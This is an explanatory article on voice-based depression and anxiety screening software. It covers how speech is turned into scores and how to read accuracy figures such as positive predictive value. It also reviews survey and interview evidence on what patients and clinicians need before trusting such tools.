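# What voice-based mental health screening must show to be trusted: data control, accuracy across groups, and professional endorsement

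## How a speech sample becomes a mental health score

A voice screening tool is software that estimates from speech whether a person is likely to have a mental health condition, most often depression or anxiety. Half a minute of talk about a favourite holiday is enough. The software measures features of speech, such as pitch or the length of pauses, that are associated with a health condition, and turns them into a score. Researchers call these features voice biomarkers.

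Axios reported in *"Voice biomarker" tech analyzes your voice for signs of depression* (2022) that hospitals and insurers were installing such tools on their phone lines, doctors' offices and senior centres had begun using them, and employers wanted them for staff help lines. Some products, such as the consumer app Sonde Mental Fitness, involve no clinician. The app encourages people to keep a daily voice journal, which it checks for signs of stress.

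### Why depression might change a voice

In 1921 the German psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin described depressed patients as speaking "in a low voice, slowly, hesitatingly, monotonously". Psychiatrists now regard such speech as part of psychomotor retardation, a slowing of movement and thought that is a prominent feature of depression, according to *Using speech recognition technology to investigate the association between timing-related speech features*. This slowing could plausibly affect speech. *An examination of the language construct in NIMH's research domain criteria* notes that a speaker has to coordinate jaw, lips, tongue and vocal folds to the millisecond. But context also affects speaking rate, so slow speech alone is weak evidence of depression.

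The evidence is much better for some speech features than for others. Speech rate is the most promising rhythm or melody cue, according to *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection*, a review of reviews. In *Multimodal digital assessment of depression with actigraphy and app*, a study from Hong Kong, 54 people with major depression articulated more slowly than 41 people without it. The difference also held for patients in remission, so it is less clear that slow speech indicates a current episode.

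Pitch, probably the first feature a layperson would think of, does worse. *The Role of Voice Acoustics in Depression Assessment* (Cantor-Cutiva, Carrillo-González and colleagues, 2026) pooled six studies and found that depressed speakers' voices were on average 1.82 hertz lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.56). Only three of the six studies reported men and women separately, so combining them could have obscured a real effect.

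The mechanism is also unsettled. None of the 17 studies in that review compared voice measures with brain measurements. Tao, Li and colleagues (2026) did so in *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* and found that their speech model's estimates correlated with brain rhythms while people looked at emotional faces. The study had usable brain data from 33 people.

### From recording to result

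The fullest public account of the processing steps covers the models of Kintsugi, a Californian company that has since closed and released its software. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025) tested the first version of the models. *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (Abramenko, Stein and Vaz, 2026), written by the company's machine learning team, described a later one.

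A volunteer records an answer to the question "How was your day?" on a phone. The microphone turns changes in air pressure into numbers. At the usual rate for speech processing, 16,000 numbers a second, a 30-second recording contains 480,000 numbers.

**Cleaning.** Software converts every file to the same format, to reduce differences between devices, and finds the stretches that contain speech. In its notes on the released model, Kintsugi asks for 30 seconds of speech after this step, so someone who pauses a lot has to record for longer. Many recordings fail at this step. Mazur and colleagues lost 6,574 of the 21,472 people who met their entry criteria, nearly a third, to invalid audio files.

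Phone calls need more work because two people are talking. In *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025) used calls between members of a US health plan and their case managers. They separated the two speakers and removed personal details. They also used white noise to mask the part of each call where the case manager read out a depression questionnaire, because the model could otherwise have picked up the answers directly.

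**Feature extraction.** The older method uses features that people designed. A program cuts the recording into short overlapping windows and computes the same quantities for each. Tao and colleagues used 25-millisecond windows starting every 10 milliseconds, which gives about 3,000 windows in half a minute. Pitch, or fundamental frequency, is the number of times the vocal folds vibrate per second. Jitter is the small variation in that frequency from one vibration to the next, and shimmer is the small variation in strength. The program can also count words per second and compare silent time with speaking time over the whole recording.

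In the newer method, a neural network learns the features from recordings, so researchers don't choose them. Abramenko and colleagues started from Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI had trained on 680,000 hours of audio. They adapted it with about 44,000 recordings from 23,743 people, each paired with that person's questionnaire results. The adapted network converts a 30-second segment into 768 numbers, called learned features, and a smaller network converts these into one score for depression and one for anxiety. None of the 768 numbers corresponds neatly to pitch or pauses, so a doctor cannot use them to find out why a patient scored high. Partly for this reason, Zabalza-Zudaire, Sayar-Beristain and colleagues plan to give learned features only a secondary role in their Spanish hospital study (*The VOICE-DEP study protocol*, 2026).

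Kintsugi's volunteers made all their recordings within a few minutes and filled in the questionnaires once, so developers can't use this data to train a model to tell a passing low mood from a permanent quality of someone's voice. The Spanish team will record 25 patients five times over four months to see whether their speech changes as their depression does.

The first Kintsugi model produced a score between 0 and 1. It reported scores above 0.5631 as "Signs of Depression Detected" and scores below 0.4449 as "Signs of Depression Not Detected". Scores in between were indeterminate and reported as "Further Evaluation Recommended", which leaves the decision to a clinician. Mazur and colleagues chose these cut-offs to keep both false positives and false negatives low, but a clinic more worried about missing people with depression could lower them.

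**Display.** Kintsugi's *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, a slide deck for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes software that runs in the background of a telehealth call and cues the clinician to ask more questions. The slides call the process "invisible to the patient". According to the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) model registry, clinicians using a similar tool from Canary Speech collect at least 40 seconds of speech and see the result almost at once. With consumer apps, users read the result themselves, often with no professional at hand.

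### Questionnaires and the clinical interview

To train or test a tool, researchers need a right answer for each speaker. They get it from a questionnaire or interview, called the reference standard.

The questionnaire for depression is usually the PHQ-9, which has nine questions about the past two weeks. People rate how often each symptom bothered them from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total between 0 and 27. A total of 10 or more suggests at least moderate depression, and 20 or more is severe. One question covers "speaking so slowly that other people could have noticed", as *Natural Language Processing as an Emerging Tool to Detect Late-Life Depression* notes, so the form overlaps a little with what the voice tool measures. The GAD-7 is the equivalent form for anxiety, with seven questions and a total between 0 and 21.

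The SCID-5 is a structured interview in which a clinician works through the diagnostic criteria and decides whether the person has a mental disorder. It takes far longer than a form, and most large voice studies have not used it, but Kintsugi used it as the comparison in the study it submitted to the FDA.

The choice of reference standard limits what a score can mean. Abramenko and colleagues designed their depression and anxiety scores only to rise as PHQ-9 and GAD-7 totals rise, not to give the probability of illness. Across the test group, people's depression and anxiety totals on the questionnaires had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. The model's scores for the two conditions had a correlation of 0.999, so someone who receives separate results for depression and anxiety gets nearly the same information twice. The developers call the reason for this higher correlation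 an open question.

### How to read the accuracy figures

Suppose 100 people use a tool and ten of them have depression. The tool is right for 70 percent of those with depression and 70 percent of those without it, close to what both Kintsugi teams reported.

| | Have depression | Do not have depression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the person | 7 | 27 | 34 |
| Tool clears the person | 3 | 63 | 66 |
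| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, here 7 of 10. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool clears, here 63 of 90. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 7 of 34, or about 21 percent.

Positive predictive value falls as the condition gets rarer, even if the tool stays the same. Mazur and colleagues reported a positive predictive value of 69.3 percent, but just over 45 percent of their volunteers had high PHQ-9 scores. They put the share of Americans with major depressive episodes at 8.6 percent. At that rate, the sensitivity (71.3 percent) and specificity (73.5 percent) they reported would give a positive predictive value of about 20 percent. Their figures also leave out the indeterminate results, which made up a fifth of the recordings in the validation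 set.

The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a tool separates people with a condition from people without it, and it doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool has an AUC of 1. Abramenko and colleagues reached 0.79 for depression. AUC is useful for comparing models, but a clinic cannot use it to determine how many of its flagged patients have the condition.

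All these measures treat the reference standard as correct, which it sometimes isn't. Mazur and colleagues report a sensitivity and specificity of 88 percent for the PHQ-9 itself. A tool that matches PHQ-9 results may therefore be reproducing their errors.

A flag should not be treated as a diagnosis, because the tool raises 27 false alarms for every seven correct ones. Screening picks out people who need a closer look, after which a clinician may diagnose a particular disorder. Mazur and colleagues wrote that the tool should not be used alone even for screening. Companies have described the role of their products differently. In 2022, Axios reported that Kintsugi wanted FDA clearance as a diagnostic tool, while Sonde's chief executive called his company's product an early warning system.

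### Sound and words

Unlike the acoustic features covered so far, which describe how a voice sounds, linguistic features describe the words a person chooses. Software extracts them by transcribing the recording and analysing the text. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026), a study of routine primary care visits, links depression to more frequent use of words such as "I" and "me", more talk of sadness and a less positive tone. The doctors in those visits used "I" and "me" more often too.

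Karlin and colleagues ran a sound model and a word model side by side and combined their results with weights. Other developers prefer to use sound alone. Lombardo, Esposito and colleagues (2025), in *Speech analysis and speech emotion recognition in mental disease*, argue that people can easily mask what they say but cannot control the speed, energy and pitch of their speech. This claim is too strong, since anyone can deliberately slow down or speak louder, though it is harder to keep this up unnoticed. Kintsugi avoided transcription for a different reason, to protect patients' privacy.

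What a patient says can affect the score even when they are told, correctly, that the software makes no transcript. Axios told its readers that these systems analyse how people talk "but not what you say". Abramenko and colleagues tested a similar claim by cloning the voices from 590 recordings and having every clone read the same passage, so that all the speakers used identical words. The AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.69 with a passage from *Frankenstein* and to 0.67 with one from *1984*. Some of the drop may be due to the synthetic speech, which the model had never met in training, but the developers concluded that words contributed substantially. This is unsurprising, because they had trained part of the sound model to reproduce the internal output of a text model.

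### Trust and the three demands

A tool is trustworthy if it has the properties that make it deserve trust, whether or not people actually trust it. Kintsugi's chief executive told Axios that about 80 percent of patients agreed to have their voice analysed. That is a sign of trust, or at least of willingness, but it doesn't show whether the software was accurate or the recordings were safe.

One of the main things patients, clinicians and regulators ask for is control over the recording, because a voice can identify the speaker as well as show possible signs of illness. Deleting the audio may not be enough to protect the speaker's identity. *Mazur Supplemental Materials* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first Kintsugi model's features included speaker embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a voice well enough to recognise the speaker. *IHearYou* (2025)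 addresses the privacy problem by running the whole analysis on a home network instead of in the cloud.

People also want proof that a tool is accurate for every sex, age, ethnicity and language, because all of these can affect a voice even in healthy speakers. In Mandarin, for instance, pitch distinguishes words, and Tao and colleagues warn that pitch cues from non-tonal languages are likely to fail there. Kintsugi's slides describe its product as "language-agnostic", but its notes on the released model say the data is predominantly American English.

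The remaining demand is for approval from professionals or health bodies, because patients and doctors cannot check a voice score themselves. A doctor can review a patient's nine PHQ-9 answers, but not the 768 unnamed numbers behind a voice score. In January 2026, the American Psychiatric Association's *Vocal Biomarkers for Mental Health* described the technology as promising but "not yet ready for use in practice".

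## What patients, the public and clinicians say they need

Researchers have rarely asked people about voice screening itself. More often they have asked about related technology, such as phones that track behaviour, software that predicts mental illness, or AI that listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's notes. Those answers are useful too, but people had these other technologies in mind when they gave them.

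### A survey about a voice tool

All three demands appear in a British survey reported in *A multimodal Bayesian network for symptom-level depression and anxiety prediction* (Norbury, Fairs and colleagues, 2026). The respondents were 230 adults who had a mental health diagnosis and had tried to get help from the National Health Service in the past year. The researchers described a program that would take short samples of speech, analyse the words and qualities such as tone and pace, and send an estimate of the person's mental state to their healthcare provider before an appointment. Respondents did not try such a program themselves.

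Seventy-one percent of people were excited about the idea or somewhat interested in it, 19 percent were unsure and 10 percent were concerned. When they wrote in their own words about what would make such a tool trustworthy, they most often mentioned privacy, security and control over the recordings; good evidence of accuracy, including for different demographic groups; and endorsement by healthcare professionals or public health bodies. Seven percent were reluctant to use any AI screening tool.

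Almost all respondents (96 percent) were familiar with standard questionnaires. They tended to agree that filling in a form felt like an impersonal tick-box exercise and gave them no room to explain their answers. They liked the idea that a voice tool could pick up more than words and wouldn't make them average two weeks of symptoms into one number. But they also valued being able to take their time over a form. Some worried that a voice tool would not give them long enough to consider their answers, so a 30-second recording may suit a busy clinic better than it suits them.

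The survey's obvious weakness is that a vendor ran it. Two of the six authors founded thymia, which develops and sells mental health assessment software. Three others work there, and the sixth has been its paid consultant. This weakens the 71 percent figure more than the list of demands, because a vendor has little to gain from reporting that its future users want privacy and outside approval.

The sample is a problem for both. The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, so everyone who answered was already used to giving personal information to strangers online. According to the supplement to the 2025 preprint of the same study, 216 of the 230 respondents were somewhat or very comfortable with technology, 206 (90 percent) were White, and only seven were Black. The call for accuracy across demographic groups therefore came from a mostly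 White sample, and the survey provides very little evidence of what patients from ethnic minorities want.

### Eighty interviews about passive sensing

A survey can show that people want evidence of accuracy, but interviews are better for finding out what evidence they would accept. For *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, Rai and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 adolescents, 20 caregivers (all parents), 20 clinicians and 20 developers in the United States for about 45 minutes each.

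They asked about "computer perception", meaning software that infers a person's condition from data that phones and wearable devices collect continuously. The data included voice, location, movement and social media activity. Collecting all of this continuously is more intrusive than a single recording that someone chooses to make, so people may have set stricter requirements than they would for a voice screening tool.

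The interviews took place between January and August 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, and opinions about AI may have changed a lot since then. The paper's abstract describes all 20 adolescents, aged 12 to 17, as having a diagnosis such as autism, anxiety or Tourette syndrome, but its table of participants lists nine with no clinical diagnosis or symptoms.

Two researchers coded every transcript. The team then grouped what people said into five criteria, most with two parts, and counted how many people raised each part.

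| Criterion | What people asked for | Developers (20) | Clinicians (20) | Adolescents (20) | Caregivers (20) | All (80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with existing knowledge | Results match their own beliefs and experience | 3 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 17 |
| | Results match other sources they trust | 1 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 22 |
| Rigour | Extensive, representative training data | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| | Evidence of accuracy and validation | 6 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 19 |
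| Explanation | The variables behind a result | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| | Clear criteria for classifying people | 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Complexity | Allowance for how complicated illness is | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| | Allowance for differences in symptoms | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Supporting role | Help for clinicians, not a replacement | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 12 |

At most 22 of the 80 people raised any one point. The interviewers asked open questions, so the counts show what came to mind. Only 19 people mentioned validation, but a parent among the other 61 might still refuse an untested tool. The counts are also rough, since the table lists no adolescents who thought software should only support clinicians, yet the paper quotes two who did.

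People's comments are more informative than the number who made them. One developer asked whether a Black woman with breast cancer should trust a model trained mostly on White women. A caregiver wanted to see the software validated on "a recognized cohort", and a clinician wanted proof that it was correct and that using it had made a difference to patients. The accuracy figures that developers usually publish can't show that difference, because a tool can be accurate without improving anyone's care.

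Another clinician wanted to know how the software turned a measurement into a category: "Why is the cutoff 15 and not 20?" A doctor could ask the same about Kintsugi's cutoffs. The developers had a reason for choosing them, but a doctor needs to know that reason to be able to disagree with it.

Norbury and colleagues designed their model partly to answer this kind of question. It estimates each symptom separately and shows how much each one contributes to the overall result. In their example, a doctor learns that a patient has been sleeping badly because of a sick relative, removes sleep from the calculation and gets a new estimate. The last step of the calculation is therefore easy to inspect, but the symptom estimates still come from neural networks, so the doctor cannot check how the software inferred poor sleep from the patient's voice.

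The five criteria omit control over data, the most basic of the three demands, probably because Rai and colleagues were analysing what makes a result believable. A patient can believe a result and still object to a company keeping the recording.

### Results that match what people already believe

Rai and colleagues were most worried by their finding that people trusted results that agreed with them. Adolescents said they would believe the software if its results matched how they felt and doubt it otherwise. Clinicians wanted results to fit their own impression of the patient and the established diagnostic manual.

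The paper calls this a dominant factor in trust, especially among clinicians and caregivers. The counts only partly support that claim. Only one of the 20 caregivers spoke of results matching their own beliefs, while eight wanted results to match another trusted source, such as a doctor's second opinion. Seeking a second opinion is a sensible way to check a doubtful result, unlike accepting only results that confirm what one already believes.

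People can reasonably trust their own judgement over a tool that makes many mistakes. If one person in ten has depression, a tool about as accurate as Kintsugi's will be wrong about roughly four out of five people it flags, so someone who feels fine and ignores the flag will usually be right.

Screening is supposed to find people whose problems nobody has noticed, sometimes including the people themselves. If patients and doctors accept a result only when it confirms what they thought, the tool can only make them more confident in what they already believed. Developers who want satisfied users also have a reason to build software that gives the results people expect.

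Users may also come to feel what a result describes because they have read it. One adolescent said that if they began to feel in a way that matched the software's result, they would "latch onto the idea more", and added that the idea had not been there before. Such a match is poor evidence that the result was right. This is a particular risk with consumer apps, where users often read their scores alone.

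### Borrowing trust from others

Many people in the interviews planned to rely on someone else's judgement. One clinician said it would help if "people that I trust" were already using the software. Another had noticed patients were reluctant to use products from Google, Amazon or Meta, but said "I get no questions" when recommending something from the Department of Veterans Affairs, the US agency that provides health care to former soldiers.

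Rai and colleagues consider this a rational shortcut for people without the time or expertise to examine a tool themselves. It works only if the trusted person or institution has examined the tool. A doctor may assume that the hospital checked the software, while the hospital assumes that the regulator did. The researchers therefore suggest that hospitals set up review boards to vet these tools before anyone uses them.

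The patients' silence about Veterans Affairs products is a little worrying for the same reason. It suggests that meeting the demand for endorsement with a respected name can stop people from asking about accuracy or data. This is one clinician's impression, though, and establishing how much an endorsement changes trust would take an experiment rather than interviews.

### What 500 Americans thought of AI in mental health care

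Interviews with 80 people cannot show how common an opinion is. *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care* (Benda, Desai and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 500 US adults, matched to the national population by age, race and gender. This study also recruited through Prolific, and its main questions were about AI in general and did not mention a voice tool. The survey ran in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out.

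Of 497 people, 245 (49.3 percent) thought AI would improve mental health care within five years. Black respondents were more likely than others to expect an improvement, with an odds ratio of 1.76, and women were less likely. The result for Black respondents is uncertain because there were only 66 of them, and the uncertainty range runs from 1.03, which is almost no difference, to 3.05. The researchers suggest that some Black Americans may hope AI will be fairer than human clinicians, but they did not test this.

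How highly privacy ranked among people's concerns depended on how the researchers asked. When respondents rated six possible problems, 87 percent were concerned about inappropriate treatment and 80.4 percent about a wrong diagnosis. Confidentiality came fifth, at 60.4 percent. When people described their concerns in their own words, privacy came up 98 times, slightly more often than accuracy (96) or the importance of human connection (90).

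People also wanted to understand their results. According to the abstract, 80.4 percent valued confidentiality, autonomy and understanding the factors behind their own risk. In the body of the paper, however, this figure is the share who rated understanding those factors "very important". More than 80 percent rated every value on the list at least somewhat important, which tends to happen when people don't have to choose between values.

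The researchers also asked how comfortable people would be with a diagnosis from a program that was right 90 percent of the time but could not explain its results, and 76.6 percent were uncomfortable. At 98 percent accuracy, 57.8 percent were uncomfortable. Higher accuracy reassured some people, but most were still uncomfortable without an explanation. The first Kintsugi model, with a sensitivity and specificity of just over 70 percent, is far less accurate than either hypothetical program.

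### Who gets the blame

In one scenario, a doctor used a computer program and gave a patient the wrong treatment, which caused bad side effects. Benda and colleagues report that 81.6 percent of respondents blamed the mental health professional and only 7 percent blamed the company that made the program. The 7 percent figure is probably far too low.

*Women's perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence (AI)-based technologies* (Reading Turchioe, Harkins and colleagues, 2023) reports the answers of the 258 respondents who were female at birth. These women are part of the same group of 500, so their answers are not independent confirmation, but they do reveal a mistake in the table for all 500 people. Asked who was responsible for medical errors in general, 87 of the women named the company, while the table gives only 30 for the whole group. Respondents could choose several answers, yet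 the table's numbers add up to exactly 500, so it seems to count one answer per person. The women's results are more believable. Among them, 83 percent held the professional responsible, 34 percent the company, 28 percent the hospital or clinic and 21 percent the government agency that approved the program.

Clinicians therefore have good reason to ask for evidence and official approval, since most patients will hold them responsible for a tool they did not build and cannot inspect. When the women were asked who had made sure that a hospital's new program was safe, 66 percent said the company, 58 percent the hospital and 47 percent the government agency, while 4 percent thought nobody had. If a clinic introduces a voice tool that no regulator has reviewed, many of its patients may believe that one has.

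AI can also affect how much people trust their doctor. In another scenario, a doctor found no mental health problem but an AI program did. The program was right about 80 percent of the time and could not explain its result. Fifty-three percent of respondents said the disagreement would make them question the doctor's assessment. *Differing perspectives on artificial intelligence in mental healthcare among patients* (Reading Turchioe, Desai and colleagues, 2024), a third paper on the same survey, reports that this share was 62 percent among people who rated their own mental health as fair or poor and 47 percent among those who rated it very good or excellent. A screening tool is most likely to flag people in poor mental health, and a wrong flag may make them lose confidence in a doctor who was right.

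The same paper reports that people with a history of mental illness were more worried about a wrong diagnosis than people without such a history (94 percent compared with 87 percent). The researchers compared many groups on many questions, so a few of the differences they found are probably due to chance. The respondents also knew little about AI in mental health care, so their opinions could easily change. Among the women, 89 percent said they knew "a little bit" or "almost nothing" about it.

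### A high trust figure from South Korea

The most favourable result comes from Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based early mental health screening for local public officials*. They invited 412 officials in Gyeonggi Province, and 126 took part. Of these, 73.8 percent said they trusted AI results more than the usual self-report questionnaires, and 84.9 percent were willing to have regular AI screening.

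The tool was a GPT language model that analysed short typed answers, not voice. The officials were responding to a fixed set of prompts, which the researchers had based on the topics of the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, so they were still reporting on themselves, but in sentences instead of ticked boxes. A preference for this kind of AI is weak evidence of whether people would trust software that analyses how they speak.

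There are other reasons not to rely on the 73.8 percent figure. Only four of the officials (3.2 percent) had ever used AI for a diagnosis. The researchers gave the tool to just 30 officials, after the main survey. Those who volunteered for a study of AI screening probably like the idea more than the 286 who did not respond. The researchers did not test the tool's accuracy, so nobody can tell whether the trust was deserved.

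The study is more useful on why people might want such a tool. More than half of the officials (54.8 percent) thought that colleagues would judge them for seeking counselling, and nearly half feared that it would hurt their appraisals or work assignments. Most (81.7 percent) agreed that screening themselves with AI could reduce this stigma. That depends on control over the data, because an official who fears being seen at a counsellor's office has at least as much reason to fear a stored recording that an employer could obtain.

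### Holding back when a machine is listening

People who distrust a recording can refuse it, or agree to it and then watch what they say. The best figures on this come from AI note-taking, in which software records a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 patients of a New York health system who had already experienced AI note-taking, and observed and interviewed 18 clinicians.

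Most of the patients (74.8 percent) were comfortable with their doctor using the software, and 63.1 percent said it would not change how they behaved during a routine physical examination. But 35.0 percent said they would be more likely to censor themselves when talking about mental health, as did 40.8 percent for sexual health and 51.5 percent for illegal activity. More patients were comfortable with using the software for routine notes (63.1 percent) than with AI helping to make a diagnosis (30.1 percent), which is closer to what a voice screening tool does.

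Self-censorship could make a voice tool less accurate as well as less welcome. Words can affect a score even without a transcript, so a patient who avoids mentioning a bad week may get a lower score. Choosing words carefully might also change the pace and pauses that the software measures. None of these studies tested these effects. Self-censorship would probably be less of a problem when patients answer a neutral question about a favourite holiday than when a tool runs in the background of a therapy session, where they have more to hide.

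Psychiatric patients may have particular reasons for caution. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* examined AI note-taking in consultations where people played psychiatric patients. One participant described a character who dreaded her in-laws finding out that she had seen a psychiatrist. Another said a real patient would want to know where the information was going. Only two of the eight clinicians in the study said they had asked for permission to record.

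### What people say and what they do

Whether patients agree to a recording depends heavily on what they know about it. Lawrence and colleagues showed their patients two versions of a consent request. With a brief description of the software, 81.6 percent consented, compared with 55.3 percent when the request detailed its AI features, data storage and the companies involved. Nearly all said information about who could access the recordings was important to their decision, and 59.2 percent did not want the vendor to have their data.

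Refusals in real clinics are much rarer. Lawrence and colleagues cite a report on AI note-taking at Kaiser Permanente, a large health system in California, where fewer than 0.5 percent of patients refused. By then, the software had recorded more than 2.5 million visits. The clinics told patients about it with signs or a spoken explanation.

The gap may exist because people worry more in surveys than in a real clinic, where they know the doctor and the benefit is obvious. Several New York patients said that they trusted their doctor and wanted to make the doctor's work easier. But patients in a clinic may also know less about the software, and they are under pressure to agree. One physician asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" So although a low refusal rate is good evidence that a clinic can use the software without much resistance, it is weak evidence that patients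 would still agree if they understood where their voice data was going.

*Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* reports that some respondents opposed AI recording in all circumstances, and it recommends giving patients a real opportunity to refuse and seeking consent again for each new use. Studies in which people try a tool will tend to miss this group. In *A multimodal dialog approach to mental state characterization* (2023), people with and without mental disorders talked to an automated system that analysed their speech, language and faces, and both groups found it acceptable. Acceptance after use is stronger evidence than enthusiasm about a description, but everyone in the study had already agreed to take part.

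Kintsugi's claim that about 80 percent of patients agreed to voice analysis is hard to interpret for the same reasons. The figure is close to the 81.6 percent who consented in New York after reading the brief description. Without knowing what Kintsugi's patients were told before they agreed, we can't tell how many would have changed their minds after the longer description.

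## Accuracy tests on recruited volunteers

Most of the evidence that voice screening tools are accurate comes from people who answered an online advert. Kintsugi and thymia, which ran the largest tests, paid volunteers to record themselves and fill in a questionnaire, then checked how closely the software's results matched the questionnaire scores. This is a cheap way to try a tool on thousands of people. But the volunteers made their recordings for money, not as part of their care, and both companies were testing their own products.

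### Kintsugi's first test

Between February 2021 and July 2022, Mazur and colleagues advertised on Reddit, Craigslist, Facebook and Instagram, offering $5 for a survey and a recording. Three of the five researchers worked for Kintsugi and held equity in it. The adverts drew 85,530 people, but the team excluded 64,058 for failing the entry criteria and another 6,574 for unusable audio, which left 14,898, or 17 percent of those who had enrolled. The team trained the model on 10,442 of them and measured its accuracy on the other 4,456, the validation set.

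The software gave a yes-or-no answer for 3,536 people in the validation set, with a sensitivity of 71.3 percent (95% confidence interval 69.0 to 73.5) and a specificity of 73.5 percent (71.5 to 75.5). Both figures exclude the other 920 people, whose results were indeterminate. Across the whole validation set, the result was correct for roughly 58 percent of people, wrong for about 22 percent and indeterminate for about 21 percent.

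According to the supplement by Mazur and colleagues, people with indeterminate results had an average PHQ-9 total of 9.7, the same as the whole validation set, and their totals varied almost as widely. An indeterminate result therefore didn't mean that someone was a borderline case. Half of the people the software wrongly cleared had totals of 13 or more, well above the cut-off of 10, so the cases it missed weren't all mild. Accuracy also differed greatly between men and women, which the overall figures don't show.

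Mazur and colleagues don't say, in their paper or its supplement, which recordings they used to set the thresholds. A safer design uses separate groups of people for training the model, choosing its settings and running the final test. The team had only two groups, with 70 percent of the recordings for training and 30 percent for validation, so they may well have set the thresholds on the validation set. If they did, the reported accuracy is too high because the thresholds suit those particular people, though with two thresholds and more than 4,000 people the effect is probably small. It would be larger if the team had also compared versions of the model on the same set, and they don't report whether they did.

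### What the results mean for 1,000 people

Mazur and colleagues reported a positive predictive value of 69.3 percent. A clinic that screens everybody would get a much lower value, because depression was much more common among the study's volunteers than in the general population. The researchers suggest that depressed people may be more likely to volunteer for research on depression.

If the tool screened 1,000 people and 86 of them had depression, matching the national rate of 8.6 percent, it would correctly flag 61 of the 86 (71.3 percent) and wrongly flag 242 of the other 914 (26.5 percent). Only about 20 percent of the 303 people flagged would have depression. The table repeats the calculation for groups in which depression is more common.

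| Share with depression | Correct flags per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Missed cases per 1,000 | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6% (US estimate) | 61 | 242 | 25 | 20% |
| 20% | 143 | 212 | 57 | 40% |
| 30% | 214 | 186 | 86 | 54% |
| 45.6% (Kintsugi's volunteers) | 325 | 144 | 131 | 69% |

A flag is still informative at the national depression rate of 8.6 percent. A flagged person has a 20 percent chance of having depression, compared with about 3.5 percent for someone who gets an all-clear.

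These numbers hold only if everyone gets a yes or a no. If a fifth of people got an indeterminate result, as in the study, the clinic would have to assess those people, about 206 of them, as well as the 241 flagged ones, or nearly 45 percent of everyone it screened. The tool would spare a little over half of the patients a questionnaire, but it would wrongly clear about 20 of the 86 with depression.

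### When the questionnaire is wrong

The PHQ-9 also misclassifies people. Even with a sensitivity and specificity of 88 percent, about 185 in 1,000 people would score 10 or more at the national rate of depression, and 110 of them would not have depression.

A voice tool can add its own errors to those of the questionnaire. If, among people with the same questionnaire result, the tool is no more likely to flag those who have depression than those who don't, its sensitivity for actual depression would be about 66 percent and its specificity about 68 percent. Only 16 percent of the people it flagged would have depression.

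The true figures could be better, because a voice might reveal depression that a form misses, but a comparison with the form cannot show this. In its notes on its released model, *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, Kintsugi argues that older adults need better screening partly because they tend to underreport symptoms. If a depressed 70-year-old denies every symptom on the PHQ-9 and the software flags him anyway, the study counts this as a false alarm, even though such cases are where the tool would be most useful.

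A clinical interview is a better comparison. Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pilot Study*, a trial record, describes a study in which participants fill in both questionnaires and have a remote SCID-5 interview with a trained psychiatrist, in random order. The researchers then compare the software's output with the psychiatrist's diagnosis. But the software analyses audio from the interview itself, in which people discuss their symptoms, so even a good result would be weak evidence that it works on half a minute of talk about a favourite holiday.

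### A sound model that imitates a text model

The later Kintsugi model had a better test. Abramenko and colleagues used separate groups for training, validation and testing, with 5,353 people in the test group. Participants from all 50 US states talked for one to three minutes about subjects unrelated to mental health, such as a favourite sport or actor.

The developers adapted the speech recognition model Whisper to the new task by training small additional layers and leaving its original parameters unchanged. They trained it to predict whether a person's PHQ-9 total reaches each of the 27 possible cutoffs (at least 1, at least 2, and so on), rather than only the cutoff of 10. The model produces a single score, with a different threshold for each cutoff. A clinic can therefore look for moderate or severe depression without retraining the model.

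This version soon began to memorise its training data. The best remedy was to give the model two 30-second clips of the same person and penalise it if the clips' scores differed. The penalty is a quarter of the squared difference, so scores of 3 and 1 incur a penalty of 1. Penalising different scores is reasonable because depression doesn't come and go within a few minutes. But a person's accent and age don't change either, so the penalty may also encourage the model to rely on permanent qualities of a voice.

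Next, the developers transcribed the recordings and trained BERT, a text model from Google, to predict the questionnaire totals from the transcripts. BERT turns each transcript into 768 numbers. The developers then trained a second copy of Whisper to produce the same numbers directly from the audio. The final model combines these numbers with the features from the first copy. After training, it doesn't need BERT or a transcript.

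| Model | Sensitivity and specificity for depression | AUC for depression |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only, first version | 67.5% | 0.740 |
| Text only | 68.3% | 0.747 |
| Sound only, with the penalty for inconsistent scores | 69.7% | 0.771 |
| Sound and text together | 71.0% | 0.789 |
| Final version: sound, with imitation of the text model | 71.1% | 0.788 |

The text model did slightly better than the first sound model, so what people say about sport or holidays contains about as much information about their depression as how they sound. The final sound model did as well as sound and text combined, without needing a transcript.

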